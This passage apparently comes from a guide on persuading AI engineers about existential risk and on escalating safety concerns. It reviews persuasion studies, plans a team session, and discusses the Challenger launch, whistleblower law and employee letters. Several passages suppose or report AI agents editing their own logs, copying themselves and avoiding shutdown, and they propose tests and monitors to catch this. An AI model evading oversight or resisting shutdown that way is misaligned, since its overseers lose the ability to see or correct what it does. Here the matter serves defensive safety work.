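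The result is correct only if each estimate assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. People usually judge each step by itself, but these steps are not independent. Suppose alignment turns out to be either easy or hard, with even odds. In the easy case, the last four estimates are 30%, 20%, 10% and 5%. In the hard case, they are 90%, 80%, 70% and 45%. The averages match the table, but the chance of the whole chain is now almost zero in the easy case and 18% in the hard one. That gives about 9% overall, nearly four times the original result.

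The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published a calculation of this kind in 2021. He multiplied six estimates to reach a probability of about 5% for an existential catastrophe by 2070, and later raised it to more than 10%. Critics of such calculations point out that any story will look unlikely if it is split into enough steps, and that a single chain leaves out other routes to the same disaster. A vivid story can also easily make a disaster look too likely by hiding a weak step. The individual estimates are more useful to a team than their product. Two engineers who both arrive at 2% may disagree about every estimate, and it is most useful for them to discuss the one where they differ most.

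## Choosing material, running the session and testing its effect

Engineers need time to compare their estimates step by step, and an organiser has to decide how to use that time. Researchers have tried four formats for discussing the risks of advanced AI: reading, one-to-one conversation, a public event and a long debate.

| Format | People | Time each | What happened | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
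| Eight texts to rate | 28 researchers | About 3.5 hours | They preferred technical texts by other researchers | None |
| One short passage | 87 AI experts | Under 5 minutes | No significant change in beliefs | Yes, a neutral article |
| One-to-one interview | 82 researchers | One conversation | 51% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs | None |
| Public event | 89 attendees | About an hour | 29 raised their estimate of the risk and 6 lowered it | None |
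| Moderated debate | 22 forecasters and experts | Median of 80 hours for sceptics, 31 for the worried | Median estimates of 0.10% and 25% became 0.12% and 20% | None |

Only the trial of short passages had a comparison group, and it found no clear effect. Short passages also required the least of participants, so the trial doesn't show that the longer formats fail, but the results for those formats are less certain than they look.

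### Reading

In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 machine-learning researchers to rate eight introductions to AI safety on how much they liked each one, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* ranks a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, first. Steinhardt compares the engineer's approach, which reasons from today's systems, with the philosopher's, which reasons from the most advanced systems imaginable. Joe Carlsmith's talk about AI that seeks power, which takes the philosopher's approach, came last.

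The researchers said they wanted to hear from people who work on AI and to see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear. An organiser can therefore reasonably begin with a technical text by a peer, but the exact ranking means little. Steinhardt averaged 5.7 out of 7 for liking, and a talk by Gates, who was also running the study, averaged 5.4. One reader of the results calculated that a gap at least that large would appear about 29% of the time if people liked the two equally. Everyone also saw the authors' names and received the texts in the same order, so the study cannot separate the effects of style, author and order.

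Another reader objected that the best-liked texts say the least about existential risk. The two that discuss it most directly, by Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, were liked least. A gentle text might win approval because it leaves out the claim people would dispute, and its readers might then work on problems that have little to do with extinction. Gates and Burns measured approval, not changes in belief, so we can't tell from the pilot whether the objection is right.

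A third reader thought the study assumed the arguments were correct and treated disagreement as a problem of presentation. That is a serious complaint if the aim is accurate belief, because some of the researchers who disliked Carlsmith's talk may have sensibly judged that a long chain of premises is weak evidence.

Severin Field did measure beliefs, in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* AI experts rated the same nine statements before and after reading one of four passages, which he assigned at random. One came from an essay by Stuart Russell that Gates and Burns had also used, and another from Bill Joy's warning in Wired. The third was a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and the fourth was a news article about misuse of AI that mentioned neither superintelligence nor extinction.

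They became slightly more worried on average, but not by enough to rule out chance. Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing. Field concludes that arguments backed by experts are received better than alarming scenarios, but the differences he found between passages were not statistically significant, so the evidence for this is weak.

Field suggests that so little changed because the experts had firm worldviews and may have been defensive. It is at least as likely that a few minutes' reading was too little, or that the trial was too small to show an effect. Only 87 of the 111 participants continued past the reading, about 22 per passage. If the people who quit were the ones annoyed by their passage, the survey also missed the strongest reactions. One person who stayed complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another said that anyone with a scientific brain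 knows not to extrapolate naively from a graph.

Vivid writing has also had limited success on climate change. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which American parents read AI-written letters on the subject. The letters had little effect even when they increased emotional engagement, and the study suggests that a single exposure may not be enough to change deeper beliefs.

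### One-to-one conversation

Gates wrote to 86 of the 97 interviewees about five months after their interviews in early 2022. Of the 82 who replied, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new at work.

Gates did not ask which way their beliefs had changed. About 45% of those who had ever accepted the argument about unintended goals reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the others. Perhaps the sceptics learned an argument they hadn't known and still rejected it, which would count as a success. Those who had accepted the argument were more likely to have taken new action (nine of 47, compared with three of 35).

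Gates acknowledges several biases in the published analysis. Gates skipped some questions when people seemed frustrated or uninterested. Of 58 interviewees, 24 said they had changed their mind about something during the conversation, but Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to say yes. One person sorted most of the answers into categories knowing whose they were, and Gates did not thoroughly check the results. Gates also thinks it probably helped to be friendly, to know the arguments and to have a research post at Stanford. A busy colleague without those advantages might do worse.

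Gates later founded Arkose, a nonprofit that held calls with 311 machine-learning professionals between December 2023 and June 2025. Only 52% of them gave feedback. Arkose reported that 78% of those who did said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety, which is about 41% of everyone it spoke to.

The gains were also mostly small. Arkose's *Organizational Updates & Ways to Get Involved* breaks down 86 earlier answers, in which 62% reported an acceleration of up to three months and three people reported a significant change of direction. Since only 2.3% of the people Arkose contacted responded, those who took a call were probably already unusually interested.

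Marius Hobbhahn's *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022) draws on 100 to 200 conversations, mostly with PhD students. He found that people who agreed the problem was serious still rarely changed what they worked on, so he stopped trying to convince them and began explaining why some researchers are worried. This also made it easier for him to take criticism seriously, because he no longer had to treat his own view as settled. These are one person's impressions, but they are consistent with the gap between belief and action in Gates's follow-up.

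A conversation lets the speaker skip what the listener already knows and spend the time on the step of the argument they doubt. But Arkose put the total cost at around $1,000 per call. A company can hold these conversations for less because its engineers already work there.

### An hour in a lecture hall

In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, discussed the argument for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and took audience questions for another 13. Soares and Kestin then wrote *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, so they were assessing their own event.

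Most attendees were already worried. They estimated the chance of extinction or a similar loss of human power if companies develop AI largely unimpeded. The median estimate was in the 40–60% band before the event and the 60–80% band after it. The change depended on how familiar people said they were with the subject.

| Familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
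| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 points |

One more person, who had heard nothing about the subject before, also gave a higher estimate afterwards.

None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates. They may have heard the arguments before. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts could also make better use of the counterarguments Kestin raised, such as the point that language models may understand human values. But the result might be chance. If experts raised their estimates at the same rate as the people who knew "a great deal", about one in twelve groups of ten experts would include nobody who did.

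The newcomers' answers are a reason for caution as well as a sign of success. The groups had similar estimates before the event, but after an hour with one persuasive speaker, the less familiar people tended to give higher estimates than the experts. Confidence also rose most among those who had known only a little, by 0.8 on a five-point scale. The newcomers may be right about the risk, but nobody tested whether they could explain it.

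### Eight weeks of debate

The Forecasting Research Institute allowed much more time for its debate in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the debate between 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried about AI. The participants wrote forecasts, argued on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks, in which each had to summarise the other's view.

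By the end, the median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% among the worried and 0.12% among the sceptics. Six of the worried had lowered their forecasts, but three of those six said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to AI risk. The debate therefore probably explains only part of this small change.

In a closing survey, each side could summarise the other's main arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be why they still disagreed. The disagreement lasted partly because the organisers had chosen people who disagreed strongly, and the sceptics had already kept their forecasts below 1% in an earlier tournament where people tried to persuade one another.

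The groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. The worried group was willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, and noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for other species. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. Neither habit is foolish, and another hour of argument is unlikely to change either.

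The two groups disagreed a great deal about timing. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the worried group put the chance of at least one of several severe outcomes at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%, far closer than their forecasts for this century.

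The participants and organisers suggested about 250 events that could happen by 2030 and might change people's minds. One of the best was METR or a similar group finding that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning whether this had happened was expected to narrow a typical gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

Rosenberg and colleagues show why the effect is so small with an example of a sceptic whose estimate is 1%. She thinks a certain finding has a 20% chance of appearing. Her estimate would rise to 3.37% if it did and fall to 0.41% if it didn't, so the average is

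0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% ≈ 1%

If a person's beliefs are consistent, this sum equals their current estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues' example uses an unusually informative finding, and even the alarming result leaves her far below 20%. One demonstration will probably not turn a sceptic into a believer.

Still, the sceptics said demonstrations would affect them more than theory. Speakers in 2026 can show the records of the Hugging Face break-in, which didn't exist when these groups met.

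### A 90-minute session

No trial has tested a complete session for a team of engineers, so the following plan is partly guesswork. In it, a peer and an outside expert speak to the twelve people responsible for the agents' logs.

A week before the session, the organiser collects the questionnaire and sends two texts that together take no more than half an hour to read. One should be a technical text by a machine-learning researcher and the other a text by a critic such as Narayanan or Kapoor. The organiser should state plainly in the invitation that the session is about existential risk. Meanwhile, the peer uses a test system to check whether an agent can alter its own logs, because the demonstration will fail badly if it can't.

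The session opens with the question "If an agent changed its log last night, how would we find out?" Everyone writes an answer before anybody speaks, so that the most senior person doesn't influence the others. Opening this way follows Hobbhahn's advice to start with a technical problem. He also usually doesn't mention extinction unless somebody asks, but that would be evasive here because the engineers might fix the logs without hearing the argument about extinction that led to the meeting.

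After ten minutes, the peer shows the flaw and takes questions about it for fifteen minutes. The outside expert then has twenty minutes to explain what similar flaws could mean in far more capable systems, and should use the word "extinction" early. The expert uses the questionnaire to decide what to leave out.

The next half hour, a third of the session, is for objections. The Harvard audience got 13 minutes out of about an hour. As in the long debate, before answering an objection, the speaker restates it until the person who raised it agrees with the summary. Someone writes each objection on a board beside the step it challenges. Any objection the expert can't answer stays on the board, and the expert replies in writing within a week.

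The last quarter of an hour is for choosing a task. Thirteen of Gates's interviewees were potentially interested in alignment research, and almost all of them said they would need to learn more, or to have a specific question or an incentive. Hobbhahn likewise found it most helpful to suggest something close to a person's current work. The manager should therefore bring three tasks that take two weeks or less:

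1. Move the logs to storage that agents can't write to.
2. Connect a monitor to the evaluations that don't have one.
3. Run an agent forty times with a decoy log and count how often it edits the log.

A sceptic may prefer the third task because it tests the claim. Each task the team accepts gets an owner and a date, and the organiser checks on it a month later. Arkose offered similar check-ins, and 114 of the people it called set goals, though that number doesn't show whether the goals led to more work.

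### How it goes wrong

Some failures are visible during the session, and others appear only when the organiser looks at the tasks or the second questionnaire.

- The speaker sounds alarmist. Hobbhahn found that people who heard about extinction first often suspected a "Pascal's mugging", in which somebody demands action by combining a tiny probability with an enormous loss. The sign is that people argue about the percentage and nobody asks how the catastrophe would happen. The speaker should go back to the demonstration.
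- The session feels like recruitment. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the AI researcher Naomi Saphra compares academics' suspicion of the field to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Such an audience is polite, asks nothing and leaves quickly.
- People are thinking of a different subject. Many of the academics Hobbhahn met thought AI safety meant fairness, self-driving cars or medical software. Here the sign is a proposed task that is worthwhile but unrelated, such as testing a hiring tool for bias.
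- Misuse takes over. Deliberate harm, such as surveillance by a government, seemed more plausible to most of Hobbhahn's listeners than accidents did. It deserves a discussion, but if nobody has mentioned unintended behaviour for ten minutes, the speaker should ask whether the same controls would stop both.
- The graph takes over. Half the objections are about extrapolation, and the team never gets to the question of control. The speaker can ask people to suppose that progress stops today and judge whether the logs are safe enough for the agents they already have.
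- The team relabels its existing work. Hobbhahn saw researchers redescribe their projects as safety research without changing them, and admits he once did the same. If every task the team chooses was already in the quarterly plan, the session has changed only the names.
- Confidence rises faster than understanding. An engineer's estimate jumps from 5% to 40%, but she still answers "don't know" when asked why a system might resist shutdown.

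### What before-and-after answers leave open

If answers change when an organiser repeats the questionnaire after the session, the session may not be the cause. In the Harvard survey, 29 of 89 people moved to a higher band, 6 moved to a lower one and 54 stayed where they were. If the 35 who moved had been equally likely to go either way, at least 29 of them would have moved up only about six times in 100,000. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but this calculation cannot separate the session's effect from other causes.

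People may have felt pressure to give a higher answer because Soares had just spent an hour arguing for one. The answers were anonymous, which reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it. Others may have changed their answer because they had thought about the question more, in which case a talk by a sceptic might also have raised some estimates.

Another problem is that forty people answered before the event but not after it. If 23 of them had lowered their estimates, as many estimates would have fallen as risen. There is no evidence that so many did, but people who disliked the talk had the most reason to leave early.

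A comparison group would help with some of this. Suppose another 89 people from the same mailing lists had spent the hour at a talk about black holes and answered the same questions, and that 12 had moved up and 6 down. Their net rise would be 6 out of 89 (7%), compared with 23 out of 89 (26%) at Soares's event. We could then credit his event with about 19 percentage points instead of 26. We still wouldn't know how much of that came from his arguments and how much from a wish to agree with him.

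### How many people a test needs

A comparison is useful only if it includes enough people. For two groups with n people in each, the smallest difference that a test can reliably detect, in standard deviations, is about

d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 ÷ n)

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. With 28 people in each group, as many as in Gates and Burns's whole pilot, d = 2.8 × √(2 ÷ 28), or about 0.75. Field's trial had about 22 people per passage, so it could reliably detect a difference between two passages only if d was 0.84 or more. Its result is therefore evidence against a very large effect, but provides little evidence about a modest one.

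Suppose engineers' estimates of the risk have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. A difference of 0.75 standard deviations is then about 19 points, three times the average rise at Harvard. To detect a 6-point difference reliably, the organiser would need about 270 people in each group.

Asking everyone beforehand makes the test more sensitive, because the analyst can allow for where each person started. If r is the correlation between people's first and second answers, the smallest detectable difference is multiplied by √(1 − r²). With r = 0.8, the multiplier is 0.6, so a test with two groups of 28 could detect a difference of about 11 points. To match the answers without names, each person can choose a code word and write it on both questionnaires.

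A single team of twelve is much too small for a statistical test. Comparing two groups of six would reliably detect only a difference of more than one and a half standard deviations, and colleagues would talk to one another between the questionnaires. With only one team, the organiser should read the individual answers instead.

### Testing it across a company

A large company can test the session's effect better by staggering the sessions. Suppose it plans to offer the session to twenty teams of twelve. It randomly assigns ten teams to November and the other ten to January. Everyone answers the questionnaire in October and again in mid-December, when only half have attended. News about AI reaches both halves, so it can't easily explain a difference between them.

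Teammates influence each other, so twelve of them provide less information than twelve strangers. If a tenth of the variation in answers is between teams, the company needs 1 + 11 × 0.1 = 2.1 times as many people for the same precision. The 120 people in each half then provide about as much information as 57 strangers. With the October answers included, the test could detect a difference of roughly 8 points, but it may miss an effect the size of Harvard's.

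The December questionnaire should come from someone other than the speakers, at least a month after the session. By then people have less reason to please the speaker and have had time to forget a weak argument. Another questionnaire in June would show whether the change lasts, but all the teams will have attended by that point, so there will be no comparison group. To keep one, the company could postpone the second set of sessions until summer, though the delay would be hard to justify if the first teams had found serious flaws.

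The organiser should decide before October what will count as success. One measure could be how well people state the argument and the best objection to it, marked by someone who doesn't know which team or month each answer came from. An engineer who explains the argument better in December has gained something, whether her estimate has gone up or down.

Behaviour needs its own measure, because people can easily say that a session affected their work. In Gates's follow-up, 15% reported a new action. If 5% would have said so anyway, about four people in a group of 28 that attended would report one, compared with about one person in a group of 28 that had not. That difference is far too small to rely on. The company's records are better evidence. The analyst can use them to count how many teams in each half have restricted their agents' permissions, protected their logs or connected a monitor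 by mid-December. Teams still waiting for the session may hear about the log flaw from their neighbours and fix their own logs, which would make the session look less effective than it was.

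## Getting a concern from staff to people who can act

A team that wants to move its agents' logs may need permission from someone who would rather launch on time. Many concerns lead to no action, either because nobody raises them or because a manager overrules the people who do. The best-documented case of managers overruling staff is the launch of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing seven people.

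### The night before the launch

The shuttle's boosters came in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against burning gas. Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters for NASA, had found soot or erosion at the seals after several flights. The worst soot followed a launch in January 1985, when the joints were at about 53°F (12°C). Rubber stiffens in the cold and closes a gap more slowly.

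On 31 July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, sent a memo to Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering. He warned that a failed joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order" and asked for a dedicated team to fix the problem. Thiokol set up a task force in August but gave it too little help, and in October one of its members, Bob Ebeling, began a memo with the word "HELP!"

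On the evening of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers expected the seals to be at about 29°F (−2°C) at launch. In a teleconference with two NASA centres, they recommended waiting until the seals reached 53°F, the lowest temperature they had experience with. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, asked whether they wanted him to launch in April. His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it.

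Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnie Thompson, repeated their case until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend a launch. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation, so a manager in Utah signed it. The NASA officials who made the final decision never heard about the dispute.

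At a normal review, the contractor had to show that it was safe to fly. Boisjoly later testified that this time the engineers had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". He couldn't do that, and when somebody asked him to quantify his concern, he could say only that the cold was "away from goodness" in their data.

Better analysis would have helped. The discussion centred on flights with soot in the joints, and because one had launched at 53°F and another at 75°F, temperature didn't seem to matter much. The undamaged flights reveal the pattern. Of the 23 flights whose recovered boosters engineers had inspected, seven had damage at these joints, including all four that launched below 65°F. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the damaged seven is

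(7 ÷ 23) × (6 ÷ 22) × (5 ÷ 21) × (4 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.004

or about 1 in 250. That somewhat overstates the evidence, since the 65°F limit comes from looking at the results. In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley analysed the same flights more fully. They estimated at least a 13% chance of catastrophic failure at 31°F, compared with about 2% at 60°F. Boisjoly later answered such criticism by saying that the engineers did not have all the temperatures available that night.

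Even a 13% risk would not have met the standard of proof that Boisjoly described, because a launch with a 13% chance of disaster will probably succeed. For the same reason, an AI researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% will lose the argument if she has to prove that a system is dangerous. But 10% is far too high if her employer has to prove that the system is safe. Safety cases put the burden of proof back on the employer (see "Building safety concerns into development work").

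### Gradual acceptance or broken rules

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, although she began studying the accident believing they had knowingly broken them to keep to the schedule. The joint's designers had expected no erosion. When engineers found some in 1981, they studied it, decided the seal had enough margin, and recorded the risk as acceptable. They did much the same when worse damage appeared. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a warning sign as normal because earlier occurrences did no harm.

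Boisjoly and his colleagues had taken part in many of those decisions, which weakened their position in January 1986. NASA's managers could reasonably ask why a seal Thiokol had repeatedly declared acceptable was suddenly unacceptable.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, criticized this reasoning. On one flight, erosion had gone a third of the way through a seal, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the seals were not supposed to erode, so the erosion was a sign that nobody understood what was happening. The record of successful flights was also weak evidence of safety, because even with a 1 in 25 chance of disaster on each flight, 24 flights in a row would succeed about 38% of the time.

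Others blame individuals more than Vaughan does. McDonald pointed out at the time that Thiokol had qualified the boosters only down to 40°F, and in his 2009 memoir he held particular managers responsible. In July 1985 NASA restricted launches because of the seals, and Mulloy formally waived the restriction for every later flight, including Challenger's last. A critic would see these waivers as evasions of a safety rule. Vaughan answers that NASA's rules allowed waivers and that people used them openly.

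Vaughan's account explains the five years before the launch better than the last half hour. By then the engineers had stopped treating the damage as normal and had said so, but the managers reversed the recommendation without any new data. Whichever view is right, both kinds of failure can happen at an AI company. A rule against launching with a known flaw offers little protection if managers can waive it every quarter. Normalisation is harder to notice because each decision looks sensible. A team might see an agent edit its log once in a test, find no harm, and add the behaviour to a list of known issues. An engineer who objects the tenth time it happens then has to explain why she accepted it before.

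### Why people say nothing

Some engineers may learn early that public safety is somebody else's job. *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), by the sociologist Erin Cech, followed more than 300 students who entered engineering programmes at four Massachusetts colleges in 2003. By graduation they attached less importance to their ethical responsibilities, to understanding the consequences of technology, and to social consciousness than when they arrived, and their concern had not recovered 18 months later. The study covered only one state and doesn't prove that the teaching caused the decline. It also measured values rather than willingness to speak up, and many engineers keep quiet about things they care about a great deal.

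*It's about power*, a 2023 study by David Gray Widder and colleagues, surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21 to learn what software engineers did about ethical concerns. The concerns ranged from a bug that might hurt users to whether a military or surveillance product should exist at all. People could sometimes get a narrow problem fixed, but had much less power over what their employer chose to build. Some refused tasks or resigned. Others felt they could not risk it because they needed the money or their visa depended on the job. The participants were volunteers, so the study is a better guide to the kinds of obstacles people face than to how common each one is.

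This matters for existential risk because the same engineer can have both kinds of concern. One team can deal with a narrow concern like "Agents can write to their own logs", but no manager she reports to can settle "We should not be building superintelligence", which challenges the company's purpose.

Fear of a bad reaction is common in ordinary workplaces too. In a 2003 study, Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, and 85% remembered an important problem they had felt unable to raise with a boss. They worried most about being seen as troublemakers, and many thought speaking up would change nothing.

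Psychological safety is the shared belief that a team won't punish people for admitting mistakes or asking awkward questions. Amy Edmondson of Harvard came to the idea through a study of eight hospital units, published in 1996. The better-led units recorded more medication errors, probably because their nurses were more willing to report them. A low number of reports may therefore mean that the system is safe or that staff are afraid to speak up. In 1999, Edmondson studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company and found that members who felt safer also did more to learn from mistakes. A 2017 review by Lance Frazier and colleagues found similar links across 136 samples and more than 22,000 people. Most of this evidence is correlational, and a team may feel safer because it already works well.

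People may also stay silent because they know that others share their concern. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose n people know about a flaw. Each gains b if anybody reports it, and whoever reports it pays a cost c, which is smaller than b. If each of them speaks with probability p, speaking and waiting are equally attractive when

(1 − p)^(n − 1) = c ÷ b

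The chance that nobody speaks is then (c ÷ b)^(n ÷ (n − 1)). If the downside of speaking (c) is 30% of the benefit (b), that chance is 9% when two people know about the flaw and 27% when twelve do. Real people are less calculating than the model assumes, and one report is often not enough. Still, making one named engineer responsible for reporting log flaws may be a simple remedy, because she can't leave it to the other eleven.

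### A manager, then an internal channel

A manager is the easiest person to tell and usually the right one when the fault is specific and the manager can fix it. Boisjoly's memo is a good model in most respects. He put his concern in writing, named the failure and its consequence, and asked for something definite, but he got a task force without enough people. The engineer with the logs could avoid this by asking for two weeks of work by a certain date or, failing that, a signed, written decision to accept the risk, because managers are more careful about a risk when they have to sign for it.

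If the manager refuses, or is part of the problem, the next step is an internal reporting channel. In October 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, in which it offers an anonymous hotline and says staff remain free to go to government agencies. In its safety policy of the same month, Anthropic promised protection from retaliation and an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven AI companies and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy.

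California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers of frontier models to have an internal channel through which certain employees can report a catastrophic danger anonymously. The company must give the employee monthly updates and pass reports to its directors every quarter. But if only three people understand how an agent could alter its logs, a manager can guess who sent an anonymous report about it.

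SB 53 also protects employees from retaliation, but only those whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. The engineer who maintains the agents' isolated environments might qualify. A colleague who builds the billing page and notices the same flaw probably wouldn't, though California's older law would protect him if he reported something he reasonably believed was illegal.

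Retaliation is hard to prove because companies can usually give another reason. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Under SB 53, once a covered employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway.

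### The board and outside evaluators

Going to the board makes sense when the executives are the problem or when important information isn't reaching the directors. It is riskier because it means bypassing people who control one's career. Leopold Aschenbrenner says he gave some of OpenAI's directors a memo about weak security and received a formal warning for it. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, and he says the company told him the memo was part of the reason. OpenAI denies that his security concerns led to his dismissal.

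Even if a board acts on a concern, its decision may not last. Helen Toner has said that two OpenAI executives brought complaints about Sam Altman to the directors before the board removed him in November 2023, and he was back within days. People who take a concern to a board should therefore provide evidence that the directors can share with the rest of the staff.

An outside evaluator can check a technical claim that a board can't, if its contract allows it to speak to staff privately and publish what it finds. Without those terms, an employee who gives it confidential information may be breaking her agreement with the company. OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises to admit evaluators could make this route more useful, but a promise of access to models doesn't guarantee that any engineer may talk to the evaluators without her manager knowing.

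### Regulators and the law in late 2026

A regulator, unlike a hotline, can compel a company to answer, but the employee's concern must fall under a law. SB 53 protects covered employees who report to California's attorney general or a federal authority. They can report a catastrophic danger, which Sayidali and colleagues explain as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. They can also report breaches of SB 53 itself, such as a false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. The law doesn't mention journalists, so it doesn't protect someone who first reports a concern on social media.

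The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Federal protections apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, and an AI system can be dangerous without breaking any law. In July 2024 a group of OpenAI whistleblowers avoided this problem by complaining to the Securities and Exchange Commission about their contracts. They said the agreements required staff to get permission before speaking to regulators and to give up rewards for doing so. OpenAI replied that its policy protected such disclosures.

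Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, so its staff can now use the law that protects employees who report shareholder fraud. That may help if the company misleads investors about safety. But according to Seetharaman's Reuters report, *Les chercheurs en IA mettent en garde les entreprises qui se précipitent*, Anthropic planned to warn investors that advanced AI could pose existential risks. An employee can hardly accuse a company of hiding a risk it describes in its prospectus. She would need to identify a more specific falsehood, such as a claim that the company monitors every test when it doesn't.

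Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would close much of the gap. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for such protections, note that federal employees have had a similar standard for decades. The bill would cover reports inside the company as well as to the government, and stop employers from forcing disputes into private arbitration.

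Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, he and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. If neither becomes law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to start again. The Democrats who take over both chambers that month seem eager to investigate AI companies, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is unclear what form their efforts will take.

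A federal law could also take protections away. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a House proposal that would override, for three years, state laws on how developers build AI models. The office of a lawmaker who wrote it said the proposal would bring frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois under federal control. Some staff in California would lose protection if the federal replacement protected fewer people than SB 53 does.

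### Signing together

A letter signed by many employees makes speaking up less risky for each of them, because a company can't easily punish a thousand people. American labour law also protects many employees who act together over their working conditions, but it generally excludes managers, and it isn't clear whether a danger to the public counts as a working condition.

The best-known early letter about AI risk from the staff of AI companies had few signatures. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to:

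- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and stop threatening people's vested pay for it;
- create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- leave alone anyone who goes public after the other routes have failed.

Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, and their caution was good evidence for their complaint.

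*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 petition, warned that automated research might speed up AI development beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. It asked the US government to support an international effort to create the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The late-July copy has 1,171 signatories, including Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen of OpenAI, and the chief scientists of Meta AI and Thinking Machines.

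The signatories did not ask any company to slow down, and they set no date or danger level at which anyone should. They also made no commitments and did not mention extinction or protection for whistleblowers. These omissions probably helped the statement get so many signatures. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that the world was in "a deadly race" and had to slow down to survive. John Schulman of Thinking Machines said he had signed because the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed, and that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily. Both could sign because signing only meant that they wanted the option of slowing down.

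An Anthropic engineer took little risk by signing a letter that her chief executive had also signed. For the same reason, her signature is weaker evidence of the signer's own views than a signature on the 2024 letter.

Collecting signatures from staff doesn't guarantee that a company will act on their concern. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In spring 2026 more than 600 Google employees asked the company to refuse classified military work. *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026) reports that in May the Pentagon nevertheless announced agreements for such work with eight companies, including Google. The smaller number of signatures may have made a difference, but so may the change in politics and the larger market for military AI.

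### Leaving

Resignation requires the most sacrifice, and it usually ends a person's access to the systems she is worried about. It makes sense when she has tried the other routes, or when staying would mean doing work she thinks is wrong. She also needs savings and, if she is a foreigner, a visa that doesn't depend on the job.

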